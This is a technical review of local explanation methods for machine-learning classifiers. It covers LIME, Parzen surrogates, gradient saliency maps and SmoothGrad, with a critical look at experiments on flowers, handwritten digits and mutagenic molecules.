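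More points would help fill the gaps, and getting them requires no new measurements because g will label any input. But the number needed grows quickly with the number of features. Dividing the range of each of 20 features in half gives about a million combinations, and 100,000 labelled points would leave at least 90% of them empty. Baehrens and colleagues warn that estimating the surrogate in many dimensions needs care. They add that the method assumes stationary data, meaning that the cases to explain come from the same distribution as the points used to build the surrogate.

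Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested the Parzen method on reviews of books and DVDs, where each word is a feature. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any review, so that they would know which words the classifier had used. They then counted how many of these words each explanation recovered. The Parzen method recovered relatively few, which they attributed to the difficulty of approximating a classifier with so many features. Their own method, LIME, recovered more than 90% in every setting.

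The Parzen surrogate does badly in this test, but the comparison is not quite even. LIME chooses among the words that occur in the review, while a gradient has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, including those whose addition would change the prediction. The test rewards a method for finding the words the model used, which is close to measuring how much each word contributed to the prediction. It does not test whether a method can find new words that would flip the label.

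### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", also imitates the classifier, but it builds a new surrogate for each case, which only needs to be accurate near that case. Ribeiro and colleagues first describe the case by simple components that are present or absent. These are words in a text, or superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels) in an image. LIME then creates thousands of altered copies by deleting random sets of words or greying out random superpixels, and runs the classifier on each copy.

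The copies closest to the original count most. A copy z at distance D from the original receives the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/w²), where w sets the width of the neighbourhood. LIME then looks for the linear function h that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − h(z′))²,

where z′ lists which components the copy retains and f(z) is the classifier's output. To keep the explanation short, it first selects K components with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, and then fits the weights of those K by ordinary least squares. The weights are the explanation.

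LIME works for classifiers that give only a label, because the output f(z) may be either a probability or 1 for one label and 0 for the other. How long it takes depends on the classifier. In 2016, with 5,000 samples on a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for one of a large image network.

### When a local fit equals a gradient

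Nothing in this procedure involves a derivative, but under some conditions the fitted weights are gradients. The cleanest result concerns a simplified version of LIME that Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. The features are continuous, the samples come from a Gaussian distribution centred on the case, all samples have equal weight, and the fit has no limit on the number of features. With independent features of standard deviation s, the fitted weight for feature j approaches

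cov(f(a), aⱼ)/s²

as the number of samples grows, where a is a random sample. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this equals the average of ∂f/∂xⱼ over the same Gaussian neighbourhood. That average is what SmoothGrad computes, a method that averages gradients over randomly shifted copies of an input. As s shrinks, the average approaches the gradient at the case itself, provided the gradient is continuous there.

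They checked this on small neural networks for one artificial and two real data sets, with s = 1. The fitted weights and the averaged gradients were close with about 100 samples, far fewer than their theoretical bounds require. They also show that the explanations of two nearby cases differ by at most G/(2s) times the distance between the cases, where G is the largest gradient the model has anywhere. Doubling the width of the neighbourhood halves this bound but makes the explanation less local.

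The equality fails for a classifier that gives only labels. The proof uses Stein's lemma, which Agarwal and colleagues state for functions whose derivatives exist almost everywhere. A label meets that condition, since its derivative is zero everywhere except on the decision boundary, but the lemma also requires that the function have no jumps. For the case at 0.5 and the earlier classifier with its boundary at x = 1, coding the labels as 0 and 1 gives an average derivative of zero for every s, but the fitted line has a slope of 0.352 for s = 1 and 0.216 for s = 0.25.

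For labels, the fitted slope is the gradient of the average label around the case. LIME's simplified version therefore does much the same as the Parzen surrogate, which gave 0.393 at this point for σ = 1. Both smooth the labels with Gaussian bumps and then take a slope, but the Parzen surrogate uses labels at the data points, while LIME uses labels at points it samples. Both also have the problem of choosing a width. For s = 0.1, the slope is about 0.000015, and only one sample in 3.5 million crosses the boundary, so a run with 5,000 samples will almost always give a slope of exactly zero.

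LIME as people usually run it on numerical tables differs from this version because it divides each feature into four bins with equal shares of the training data. Each fitted weight then applies to whether a feature lies in the same bin as in the case being explained. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derive these weights for a linear model with Gaussian samples and no penalty on complexity. Each weight is the model's partial derivative multiplied by a constant, and a feature that the model ignores gets a weight of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg present this result as encouraging, which is partly justified.

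However, the constant differs between features. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, whose slopes are equal in size, their example gives weights of 11.4 and −4.1. When they reduced the width of the neighbourhood from 1 to 0.53, the weight of x₂ fell to zero, although the model depends on x₂ as much as before. The weight comes from comparing the average output for samples inside the bin with the average for samples outside it. At some widths, the outside samples on the two sides of the bin balance, and the weight is zero.

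The constant can even be negative. Suppose a model's output rises with a feature and the case has a very low value of it. Samples in the lowest bin then tend to have lower outputs than samples in the other bins, so LIME gives the feature a negative weight even though the gradient is positive. Both signs are correct, since the low value counts against the class and raising it would increase the output. LIME's weight is therefore closer to the feature's contribution than to the output's sensitivity to it.

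The same holds for words and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that, for a linear text model and a very wide neighbourhood, LIME's weight for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the model's weight for that word and the word's value in the document. In an experiment in *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), a linear model had large weights in an area of the image that was completely black. The gradient there was large, but LIME gave the area a weight of zero because it replaced black pixels with black, which changed nothing.

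The connection is looser for nonlinear models. Garreau and von Luxburg found rough agreement between their formula and LIME's weights for a smooth regression model of house prices. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses a small text classifier of the kind used in language models and finds that LIME and the gradient share a leading term but otherwise differ considerably. The connection is weakest for models built from decision trees, whose output is constant within each region of a partition. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg warn that the standard version of LIME produces artefacts for these models that may mislead users.

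### How stable are local surrogates?

Because LIME samples at random, two runs on the same case can give different explanations. How much they differ depends heavily on the input. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) applied LIME to pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With the default 5,000 samples, the explanations changed from run to run. Repeatable explanations required about 50,000 samples, which lengthened the computation from seconds to minutes per report. Explanations vary less for images with few components. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), ten runs on each of 100 images ranked the ten most important superpixels similarly, with an average agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1.

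Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this noise for a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. LIME's explanations of 120 people were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than those of KernelSHAP, which estimates contributions by replacing sets of features with values from other people. Part of the gap is probably due to KernelSHAP evaluating the model on more inputs, since it combined each of 1,500 feature sets with 40 reference people, while LIME used 5,000 samples. Patel also replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of a broad bin before the model received it. In four of the six versions tested, LIME's weight for age moved no more than it did between repeats on the original data, so someone comparing single runs could easily have mistaken noise for an effect of the change.

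Taking more samples reduces sampling noise but not other errors. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), two other ways of fitting a sparse linear explanation had lower error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000, on all four benchmarks. The paper attributes LIME's remaining error to a constraint violated by its fit, which more samples cannot correct. The error measure is the paper's own, so the result is evidence only about accuracy by that measure.

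Choosing the neighbourhood is harder. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes its width as particularly difficult to tune when there are many features, and criticises the usual sampling for ignoring how features depend on each other. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) covers variants of LIME that change where the samples fall, including US-LIME, which concentrates on samples near the decision boundary. This should suit classifiers that give only labels, because samples on one side of the boundary all have the same label. However, if the boundary is distant, it moves the explanation away from the case.

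A good fit does not prove that an explanation is stable either. In Patel's experiment, the usual measure of how well LIME's linear function matched the model stayed almost constant while the weights changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to the choices behind it, and ask researchers to report those choices, which for LIME include the distribution of the samples. For a classifier that gives only labels, a user would learn more from repeating the explanation at several widths, since a feature that ranks first at only one width may do so because of that width.

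## What did the explanations show for flowers, digits and molecules?

Baehrens and colleagues tried their method on three data sets. The classifiers for flowers and handwritten digits gave only labels, so the explanations for those two are gradients of a Parzen surrogate. For chemical compounds, they trained a Gaussian process and differentiated its class probability directly.

### Flowers

The Iris data, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936, record the length and width of the petals, and of the sepals just outside them, for 150 flowers. Petals average about 1.5 by 0.2 centimetres in the species *Iris setosa*, 4.3 by 1.3 in *versicolor* and 5.6 by 2.0 in *virginica*. The task was to tell versicolor from the other two species combined. Versicolor petals are intermediate in size, so a rule such as "larger petals mean versicolor" fails.

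Baehrens and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 4 on 100 randomly chosen flowers and tested it on the other 50. It mislabelled 3 of the training flowers and 4 of the test flowers, a test error of 8%. The surrogate that matched the classifier most closely had a width of 0.26 in standardised units and an error of 3%.

Setosa and virginica are both labelled "not versicolor", but their explanations point in opposite directions. Longer and wider petals would make that label less probable for a setosa, whose petals are too small for a versicolor, while shorter and narrower petals would do so for a virginica, whose petals are too large. The sepals mattered less. Averaging the explanations over the combined class would cancel much of the effect of petal size, as it did for the score x₁x₂.

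Baehrens and colleagues describe the most important feature as the combination of petal length and width, whose product is roughly the petal's area. The explanation vectors support only the weaker claim that the entries for length and width tend to have the same sign, since a gradient has no entry for their product. Petal length and width also rise together across these flowers, so the data can hardly show whether area matters more than either measurement alone.

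A drawback of the narrow window is that the explanation for a typical setosa has a sensible direction but almost no length. On the two petal measurements alone, an average setosa is about 2.1 standardised units, or eight window widths, from an average versicolor, and a bump is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ high at that distance.

### Digits

For the digits, Baehrens and colleagues used 16 by 16 pixel images of handwritten twos and eights from the USPS collection, treating each of the 256 pixels as a feature. They trained a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel on 47 twos and 53 eights. It made no errors on these and mislabelled 5% of a test set of 48 twos and 52 eights. The surrogate had a width of 10.25 and disagreed with the support vector machine on 2% of the test images.

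An explanation vector for an image has one entry per pixel, so it can be viewed as an image. To make the vectors easier to read, the researchers took equal steps from each digit along its vector and displayed the result of each step. For several twos, the vector contained the strokes that an eight has and a two lacks, and adding these strokes produced something like an eight. Other twos also needed some of their own strokes removed, and some did not turn into eights at all.

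The eights changed less readily. Their vectors mostly pointed toward removing much of the digit and adding something in the lower part, where a two has its base line. Baehrens and colleagues suggest that some eights lie deep inside the cloud of eights, so the steps do not reach the twos. The procedure may also be partly responsible, because they computed each vector only once, at the original image, even though turning an eight into a two is a large step.

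The surrogate's width of 10.25 probably matters as well. Two images are that far apart if every pixel differs by 0.64. If the pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in this data set, 0.64 is about a third of that range. The vectors therefore probably reflect general differences between twos and eights as well as the particular image.

One training image labelled "two" was really a dash, included by mistake. Its explanation still showed which strokes to add and remove to make an eight. Baehrens and colleagues present this as a success, and the vector does explain the label that the classifier assigned. But it doesn't show that the label is wrong, which a person can see by looking at the image.

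This experiment is more a demonstration than a test. The figures show a selection of digits for the reader to judge by eye, and there is no count of how many edited images the support vector machine relabelled. Such a count would have been easy to make, but it would not show whether the edited images look like anything a person would write.

### Mutagenic compounds

The third experiment comes closest to the use Baehrens and colleagues had in mind. A mutagenic compound causes mutations in DNA, which usually rules it out as a drug. The Ames test detects this by exposing bacteria to the compound. The researchers took Ames results for 6,512 compounds and described each compound by its counts of 142 molecular substructures. They trained a Gaussian process on 2,000 of the compounds, half of them mutagenic, and computed explanations for the other 4,512.

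The model's area under the curve was 84%. If a mutagenic and a non-mutagenic test compound are picked at random, the model gives the mutagenic one the higher probability of being mutagenic 84% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Baehrens and colleagues checked the explanations against a list of toxicophores that Kazius, McGuire and Bursi published in 2005. Toxicophores are substructures known to make compounds mutagenic, and ten from the list were among the 142 features. The features also included five detoxicophores, substructures known to counteract certain toxicophores. For each of the 142 substructures, Baehrens and colleagues made a histogram of its gradient entries across all 4,512 test compounds, then ranked the substructures by mean entry.

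Nine of the ten toxicophores had mostly positive gradients and a mean rank of 19. The exception, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st. The five detoxicophores had a mean rank of 138, out of a possible maximum of 140. A random ranking would give five features a mean of 138 or more only about once in four million times. The model had received no information about which substructures were toxic, so Baehrens and colleagues conclude that their method could have discovered this knowledge.

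That is a strong result, but their conclusion that the findings "fully agree" with existing knowledge overstates it. The mean rank of the toxicophores is about 25 when aromatic nitrosamine is included. They attribute the failure on this group to the small number of compounds containing it, too few of which were in the training set. This is plausible, and one could test it on training sets with more of these compounds. They ran ten further random splits, which confirmed the overall results, but they do not report the rank of aromatic nitrosamine in those splits.

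The agreement is also not fully independent, because Kazius and colleagues used Ames results to help derive their toxicophores, and the model was built on the same kind of data.

A more serious problem is that a ranking over thousands of compounds does not validate any single explanation. Suppose a toxicophore has an entry of 0.3 in 60% of compounds and −0.3 in the other 40%. Its mean is 0.06, which counts as a success, but a chemist looking at one compound would see the wrong sign 40% of the time. The histograms are more informative than the means because they show this spread. But nobody made and tested the altered compounds, so there is no direct evidence that following an explanation would make a particular compound safer.

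A linear model with positive weights for the toxicophores and negative weights for the detoxicophores would also pass this test, and its explanations would rank the substructures in the same order for every compound. The ranking is therefore little reason to prefer local explanations to a global list of weights.

### Why steroids are different

The better evidence for local explanations comes from steroids, a class of compounds with a backbone of four fused carbon rings. An epoxide, a small ring of two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, normally makes a compound mutagenic. In the test set, almost all non-steroids with an epoxide had a positive gradient for it, while almost all steroids with one had a gradient just below zero.

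According to Baehrens and colleagues, this immunity of steroids is an established fact, which Glatt, Jung and Oesch first discussed in 1983 after testing epoxides on bacteria. No single weight for epoxides could describe both groups, but a Gaussian process can, because its predictions for steroids depend mostly on training compounds with similar substructure counts, including other steroids.

The researchers found a similar but weaker pattern for aliphatic nitrosamine, another toxicophore, which seemed to raise the predicted probability less in steroids than in other compounds. They knew of no earlier discussion of this in the pharmaceutical literature. A laboratory could test this hypothesis, which is arguably the most useful kind of result such an explanation can give.

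However, the gradients could also be near zero because the model's probability is almost flat around steroids, which would make every substructure's gradient small there, whether or not steroids are immune to it. Baehrens and colleagues compared steroids with non-steroids and repeated the comparison with randomly chosen compounds. This guards against a chance difference between small groups, but it does not rule out a general flattening. Reporting the gradients of other substructures in the same steroids would have helped. The slightly negative signs are some evidence that flattening is not the whole explanation, since it would shrink a positive effect without reversing it.

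The researchers had also balanced the steroids between the training and test sets before training the model, which suggests that the discovery was not entirely blind and that they already planned to look at this class.

### Two problems with the chemical test

The experiment tests the model and the explanation together. If both are right, the gradient for a toxicophore is positive. If it is not, either the model failed to learn the chemistry or the gradient failed to show what the model learned. For aromatic nitrosamine, the model is at fault if the account of the missing training data is correct. The model and the gradient can also both be wrong and still produce a plausible answer.

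The other problem is that substructure counts change only by whole units. Suppose a model's score is 8n − 4, where n is the number of copies of some substructure. With one copy, the logistic function gives a probability of 0.982 and a slope of 0.141. Removing the copy lowers the probability by 0.964, to 0.018, which is almost seven times the drop the slope predicts. In a second model with the score 4n − 2, removing the copy lowers the probability by only 0.762, but the slope at n = 1 is 0.420, so the gradient is larger even though the substructure has less effect.

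This affects the sizes of the toxicophores' gradients more than their signs. If the probability rises steadily with the count, the slope and the effect of adding a whole copy have the same sign. But the probability from a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel can rise and then fall between two whole numbers, and no real compound has a count in between that could correct the model.

### Later tests on molecules

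Later researchers have checked, for each compound, whether the highest-scoring atoms belong to the substructure responsible for the label. The usual measure is again the area under the curve, but computed within each molecule. It is the probability that an atom inside the substructure scores higher than one outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Walter, Webb and Gillet did this for mutagenicity in *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features* (2024). Their data combined several public collections, including a cleaned version of the 6,512 compounds. They took the correct answers from Derek Nexus, an expert system that marks the atoms responsible for each of its toxicity alerts. They tested integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the case and multiplies the average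 by the change in each feature, so the study doesn't directly test the plain gradient.

Walter and colleagues tested a neural network trained on Ames results, counting only compounds that had an alert and that the network correctly predicted to be toxic. The median area was 0.905, and 73% of these compounds reached at least 0.8. Common alerts dominate these figures, and when the researchers averaged the scores for each alert, only 57% of the alerts reached 0.8.

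Walter and colleagues also trained a network on labels produced by Derek Nexus, so that the alerts were the true rule behind the data. On the validation set, 82% of the compounds and 69% of the alerts now reached 0.8. Some of the earlier mismatch therefore probably came from what the first network had learned, not from the explanation method. But the second network could still have learned a shortcut, and they acknowledge that either the network or the explanation method can cause a mismatch.

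In one of their examples, integrated gradients explained an individual prediction well. The compound had an aromatic nitro group, which usually makes a compound mutagenic, but it also had a trifluoromethyl group, which prevents the effect by drawing electrons away from the ring. The network correctly predicted that the compound was not mutagenic, and integrated gradients gave the trifluoromethyl group a negative score. Other examples are less clear. In a mutagenic molecule from *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026), integrated gradients only partly marked the nitro group. The paper compares only four other molecules there, and its purpose is to promote a rival method.

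The plain gradient did well in a larger benchmark, at least on molecules that contained the relevant pattern. For *B-XAIC Dataset*, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) collected 50,000 drug-like molecules and seven tasks with known rules, such as whether a molecule contains boron or has more than four rings. They trained graph neural networks, which treat atoms as nodes and bonds as links, and analysed mainly the most accurate type. When the pattern was present, the plain gradient had an average area of 0.85, the same as integrated gradients and close to the best score of 0.87. It was worse at finding the right bonds, where it scored 0.67.

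When the pattern was absent, a correct explanation had no atom standing out. The plain gradient was correct for only about half of these molecules, and integrated gradients for 39%. SubgraphX, which searches for influential groups of atoms, was correct for 94%, but its area for patterns that were present was only 0.74.

Whether this counts against the gradient depends on what it is used to find out. A chemist who takes a highlighted atom as evidence of boron will be misled if the molecule contains no boron. But the network's output may be more sensitive to some atoms than to others, even when none of them matters to the rule, and a gradient that shows this difference measures sensitivity correctly.

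Proszewska and colleagues also replaced the intended atoms with carbon to check whether the networks used them. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, fell from about 99 to 9 for indole, a pair of fused rings. It fell only from 94 to 40 for a set of patterns that cause false alarms in drug screening. The network seems to have relied partly on other atoms for that task, so an explanation may score low because of the network rather than the explanation method.

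To remove this doubt, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, set the weights of 14 networks by hand instead of training them, so that each network detects one chemical pattern. Each network comes in two versions that differ only in the final step. One version outputs the largest m in the molecule, where m measures how strongly an atom's surroundings match the pattern. The other caps the output, and when only one atom matches, it outputs the smaller of m and 1. Both versions classified millions of real molecules without error.

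| Test | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks, pattern present (area) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Trained networks, pattern absent (share with no atom standing out) | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Hand-built networks, uncapped output (area) | 0.972 | 0.971 |
| Hand-built networks, capped output (area) | 0.500 | 0.999 |

The first two rows come from Proszewska and colleagues and the last two from Matuszek and colleagues. Capping the output drops the plain gradient from nearly perfect to chance, although the pattern and the decisions stay the same. Once m reaches 1, a small change in the input no longer affects the output, so every entry of the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients avoid this because their path starts from an empty input, where the output is 0, and passes through the region where the output rises.

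However, when Matuszek and colleagues rebuilt one network with redundant steps that left its predictions unchanged, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of the molecules. They warn against using the benchmark to rank methods, because it shows that a failure can occur but doesn't measure how often it occurs in trained networks. Their patterns also exclude rings, and therefore the aromatic groups that matter so much for mutagenicity.

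Chemists can also explain predictions without using infinitesimal changes. Roth (2026), in *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values*, splits a molecule into fragments, runs the model on every subset of them, and scores each fragment by its average effect on the prediction over every order in which the fragments can be added. A molecule with eight fragments needs only 256 runs. Roth applied the method to a set of 6,512 Ames results, reduced to 6,492 by cleaning, and reports that it identifies known toxicophores. It works even for random forests, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. But many of the subsets are not valid molecules, so the explanation depends on how the model responds to inputs unlike its training data.

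## How is the gradient computed for a deep network, and why is the result noisy?

A deep network computes its scores in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. The most common choice is the rectifier max(0, u), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Backpropagation computes the network's derivative by applying the chain rule one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, because a single formula would be impractical to write out for millions of weights. Training uses this procedure to find derivatives with respect to the weights. Explaining a decision uses it to find derivatives with respect to the input features, with the weights held fixed.

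Consider a network with two features, two hidden units and the score

s = 3·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

At the input (1, 2), the first unit receives −1 and outputs 0, while the second receives 2 and outputs 2, so the score is 2. The backward pass starts from the score, whose slope is 3 with respect to the first unit's output and 1 with respect to the second's. A rectifier with a positive input is "on" and passes the slope back unchanged, and one with a negative input is "off" and passes back zero. The slopes before the rectifiers are therefore 0 and 1. Multiplying each by the unit's weights and adding gives

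∂s/∂x₁ = 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1 and ∂s/∂x₂ = 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 1.

While x₁ is less than x₂, the gradient is (1, 1). Once x₁ exceeds x₂, the first unit turns on and adds (3, −3) to the gradient, which jumps to (4, −2), although the score doesn't jump. A network of rectifiers is linear within each region where the same units are on, so its gradient is constant inside a region and changes abruptly at the edge.

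The backward pass uses each connection about as often as the forward pass does, so it takes only a few times as much computation as one prediction, however many features there are. Estimating the same slopes by slightly changing one feature at a time would take an extra prediction per feature, or 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, cite the convenience of computing gradients without changing the model as one reason for using them with neural networks.

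### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to large image classifiers and credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar earlier technique. Their network, trained on 1.2 million images, sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. For each photograph, they backpropagated the score of the top class to the pixels. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue. They took the absolute value of each and used the largest as the brightness of that pixel in a picture called a saliency map. The published maps are averages over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

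Simonyan and colleagues also tested whether the maps could locate objects. They treated the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as examples of the object and the 30% with the lowest as examples of background. A standard program then divided the image by colour, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece. In a 2013 competition, this method had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had used location labels in training. The maps therefore contained information about where the object was, although the colour program also contributed to the result. They added that program because a map may highlight only an object's most distinctive part.

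Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the change. In the two-unit network, (4, −2) becomes (4, 2), so a user can no longer see that lowering x₂ would raise the score. The digit explanations in the 2010 paper used the sign to distinguish strokes to add from strokes to remove.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that taking the absolute value of the gradient gave clearer maps for photographs. For handwritten digits, which are always white in their data, a positive gradient was meaningful evidence for the class. They suggest that in photographs the sign depends on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background, so a white ball on a dark background produces positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background produces negative ones. Absolute values can therefore help a user locate the ball, but they don't show whether brightening or darkening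 a pixel would raise the class score.

Keeping only the largest colour channel loses information too. If a pixel's derivatives are 0.5 for red, −0.5 for green and 0 for blue, the map shows 0.5, although brightening all three channels equally would not change the score. Smilkov and colleagues also cap values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black. Because of such choices, two programs can draw rather different maps from the same gradient.

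### Probability or score?

Simonyan and colleagues differentiated a class score, while the explanation vector of 2010 is the gradient of a probability. The softmax rule that Seitz applied to Gaussian processes links the two. If f_c is the score of class c, then log p_c = f_c − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). Differentiating both sides and multiplying by p_c gives

∇p_c = p_c × (∇f_c − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ).

The probability gradient compares one class with the others, while the score gradient ∇f_c describes one class alone.

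Simonyan and colleagues explain their use of scores through a related task, generating an image to represent a class. A class's probability can increase simply because the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted to focus the image on the class itself. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less visually striking.

A class score can't be interpreted by itself. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows this by adding the same function g(x) to every score. The softmax divides each exponentiated score by the sum of them all, so the common factor exp(g) cancels and every probability stays the same at every input. But each score gradient changes from ∇f_c to ∇f_c + ∇g, where g can be any differentiable function. The probability gradient ∇p_c doesn't change, because the two copies of ∇g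 in its formula cancel when the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the two-unit network supplies the score of class A, and class B always has a score of 0. At (1, 2), class A has a probability of 0.881, a score gradient of (1, 1) and a probability gradient of (0.105, 0.105). Subtracting 5x₁ from both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged at every input, so the probability gradient also stays the same. But the score gradient for A becomes (−4, 1), which makes x₁ appear four times as influential as x₂ and seem to count against the class.

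This could happen unintentionally. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities near an input but very different score gradients there.

Probability gradients also have a drawback: they shrink towards zero when the network is very confident. One way to avoid both problems is to differentiate the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The gradient of the log-odds is ∇p divided by p(1 − p), so it has the same direction as the probability gradient without the shrinking factor. At (1, 2) it is (1, 1) in both versions of the network. The log-odds seem a better default than the score for explaining why the network chose one class and not another.

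Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that score gradients of ordinary networks look meaningful because the scores also describe what images of each class look like. If exp(f_c(x)) is proportional to how common an image x is within class c, then ∇f_c points towards images more typical of that class. They tested this on a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, adding a training objective that brought the scores closer to such a description. They report that the gradients became more structured and explanatory, and that moving the scores further from it had the opposite effect. The network trained with the added objective was less accurate, at 72.2% against 78.0% without it.

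If they are right, a crisp saliency map may partly depict the class instead of the evidence the network uses to separate it from other classes. Such a map could look convincing and still be a poor answer to the user's question.

### Why the maps look noisy

A raw saliency map of a photograph usually has bright pixels scattered over the whole image, including areas that seem irrelevant to a person. Smilkov and colleagues allow that the network may really depend on those pixels, but they prefer the explanation that the derivative fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the input, so its value at any one input is largely accidental.

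In the two-unit network, the score rises only from 2.99 to 3.04 between (1.99, 2) and (2.01, 2), but the gradient jumps from (1, 1) to (4, −2). A large network has many edges where the gradient jumps like this, and an image may lie very close to some of them.

To check this on a real network, Smilkov and colleagues added a very small amount of random noise to a photograph and tracked the gradient along the straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The two looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. Yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably, even relative to the largest entry of the gradient. The published plot covers only one pixel of one image, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

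Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how such fluctuations depend on depth. They built small, untrained networks with one input, one output, random weights and 200 rectifiers in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which one value does not help predict the next.

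The gradients at two inputs become less correlated with depth because they share fewer paths through the network. The gradient is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, and a path contributes only if every rectifier on it is on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in each layer are on for any input, and a quarter are on for both of two typical inputs. Only half of the units that are on for the first input are therefore also on for the second, so the share of paths in common halves with every layer. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2ᴸ.

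Many modern networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In networks that also use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. For 100 layers, the predicted correlation is about 0.1 with skip connections and about 10⁻³⁰ without them.

This work helps explain why gradients can be unstable, but it is weaker evidence about saliency maps. Balduzzi and colleagues studied why deep networks are hard to train, and their analysis applies only to networks before training. They expect shattering to decrease during training. Their formula also compares gradients at two inputs, whereas the speckle in a saliency map is variation in the gradient across the pixels of one input.

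Depth doesn't seem to have a simple effect in trained networks. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 image classifiers with 7 to 303 million parameters on two sets of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs. It measured how well five kinds of explanation, including saliency maps, matched regions that people had marked. In most comparisons, larger models did no better, and smaller ones often matched or beat them. All 11 belong to families with connections that bypass layers, so the study doesn't cover very deep networks without them.

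Another explanation for the noise is that features irrelevant to the class still turn on some rectifiers, and slopes pass back through those units to irrelevant pixels. Wang and colleagues describe RectGrad, a method based on this idea, which passes a slope back through a rectifier only if the slope times the unit's output exceeds a threshold.

Earlier methods also changed the rule for rectifiers. The deconvolutional network passes back every positive slope, whether or not the unit was on, while guided backpropagation passes back a slope only if it is positive and the unit was on. Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, but that it often failed on images with a uniform background.

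The result is no longer the derivative of anything the network computes. At (1, 2), the deconvolutional rule gives (4, −2) for the two-unit network, although the true gradient is (1, 1). Changing the weight 3 to −3 makes the true gradient at (2, 1) equal to (−2, 4), but both rules discard the negative slope and give (1, 1). A user would conclude that raising x₁ raises the score when it lowers it, and a reduction in noise does not make up for such errors.

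### Averaging over nearby inputs

SmoothGrad keeps the ordinary gradient but averages it over many slightly altered copies of the input. If M(x) is the gradient at x, the new map is

M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σᵢ M(x + εᵢ),

where each εᵢ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel, and n is the number of copies. Fluctuations that differ from copy to copy tend to cancel, and whatever the copies share remains. The gradients need to keep their signs for this, since 3 and −3 average to 0 but their absolute values average to 3.

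For the two-unit network with σ = 0.5, the gradient averaged over many copies is about (2.48, −0.48) at (1.99, 2) and (2.52, −0.52) at (2.01, 2). The plain gradient jumps between these two points, while the smoothed one hardly changes. At (1, 2), which is farther from the edge, the smoothed gradient is (1.23, 0.76), fairly close to the true gradient of (1, 1).

After smoothing, the map no longer describes the network at exactly one input. At (1.99, 2), a tiny increase in x₂ raises the score, but the smoothed gradient has a negative entry for x₂. Neither gradient fully describes the effect of larger changes. Raising x₂ by 0.1 increases the score by 0.10, and lowering it by 0.1 increases the score by 0.17, because the second change crosses the edge. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that smoothing makes local attributions slightly less precise but maps much clearer. The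 loss of precision is slight only if σ is small compared with the distance over which the network's behaviour changes.

With unlimited noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a blurred score, the average of the original score over the noise. It therefore faithfully explains a smoother surrogate, but how closely that surrogate resembles the network is an open question. Agarwal and colleagues proved that a simplified version of LIME estimates the same quantity, so SmoothGrad shares LIME's problem of choosing a width.

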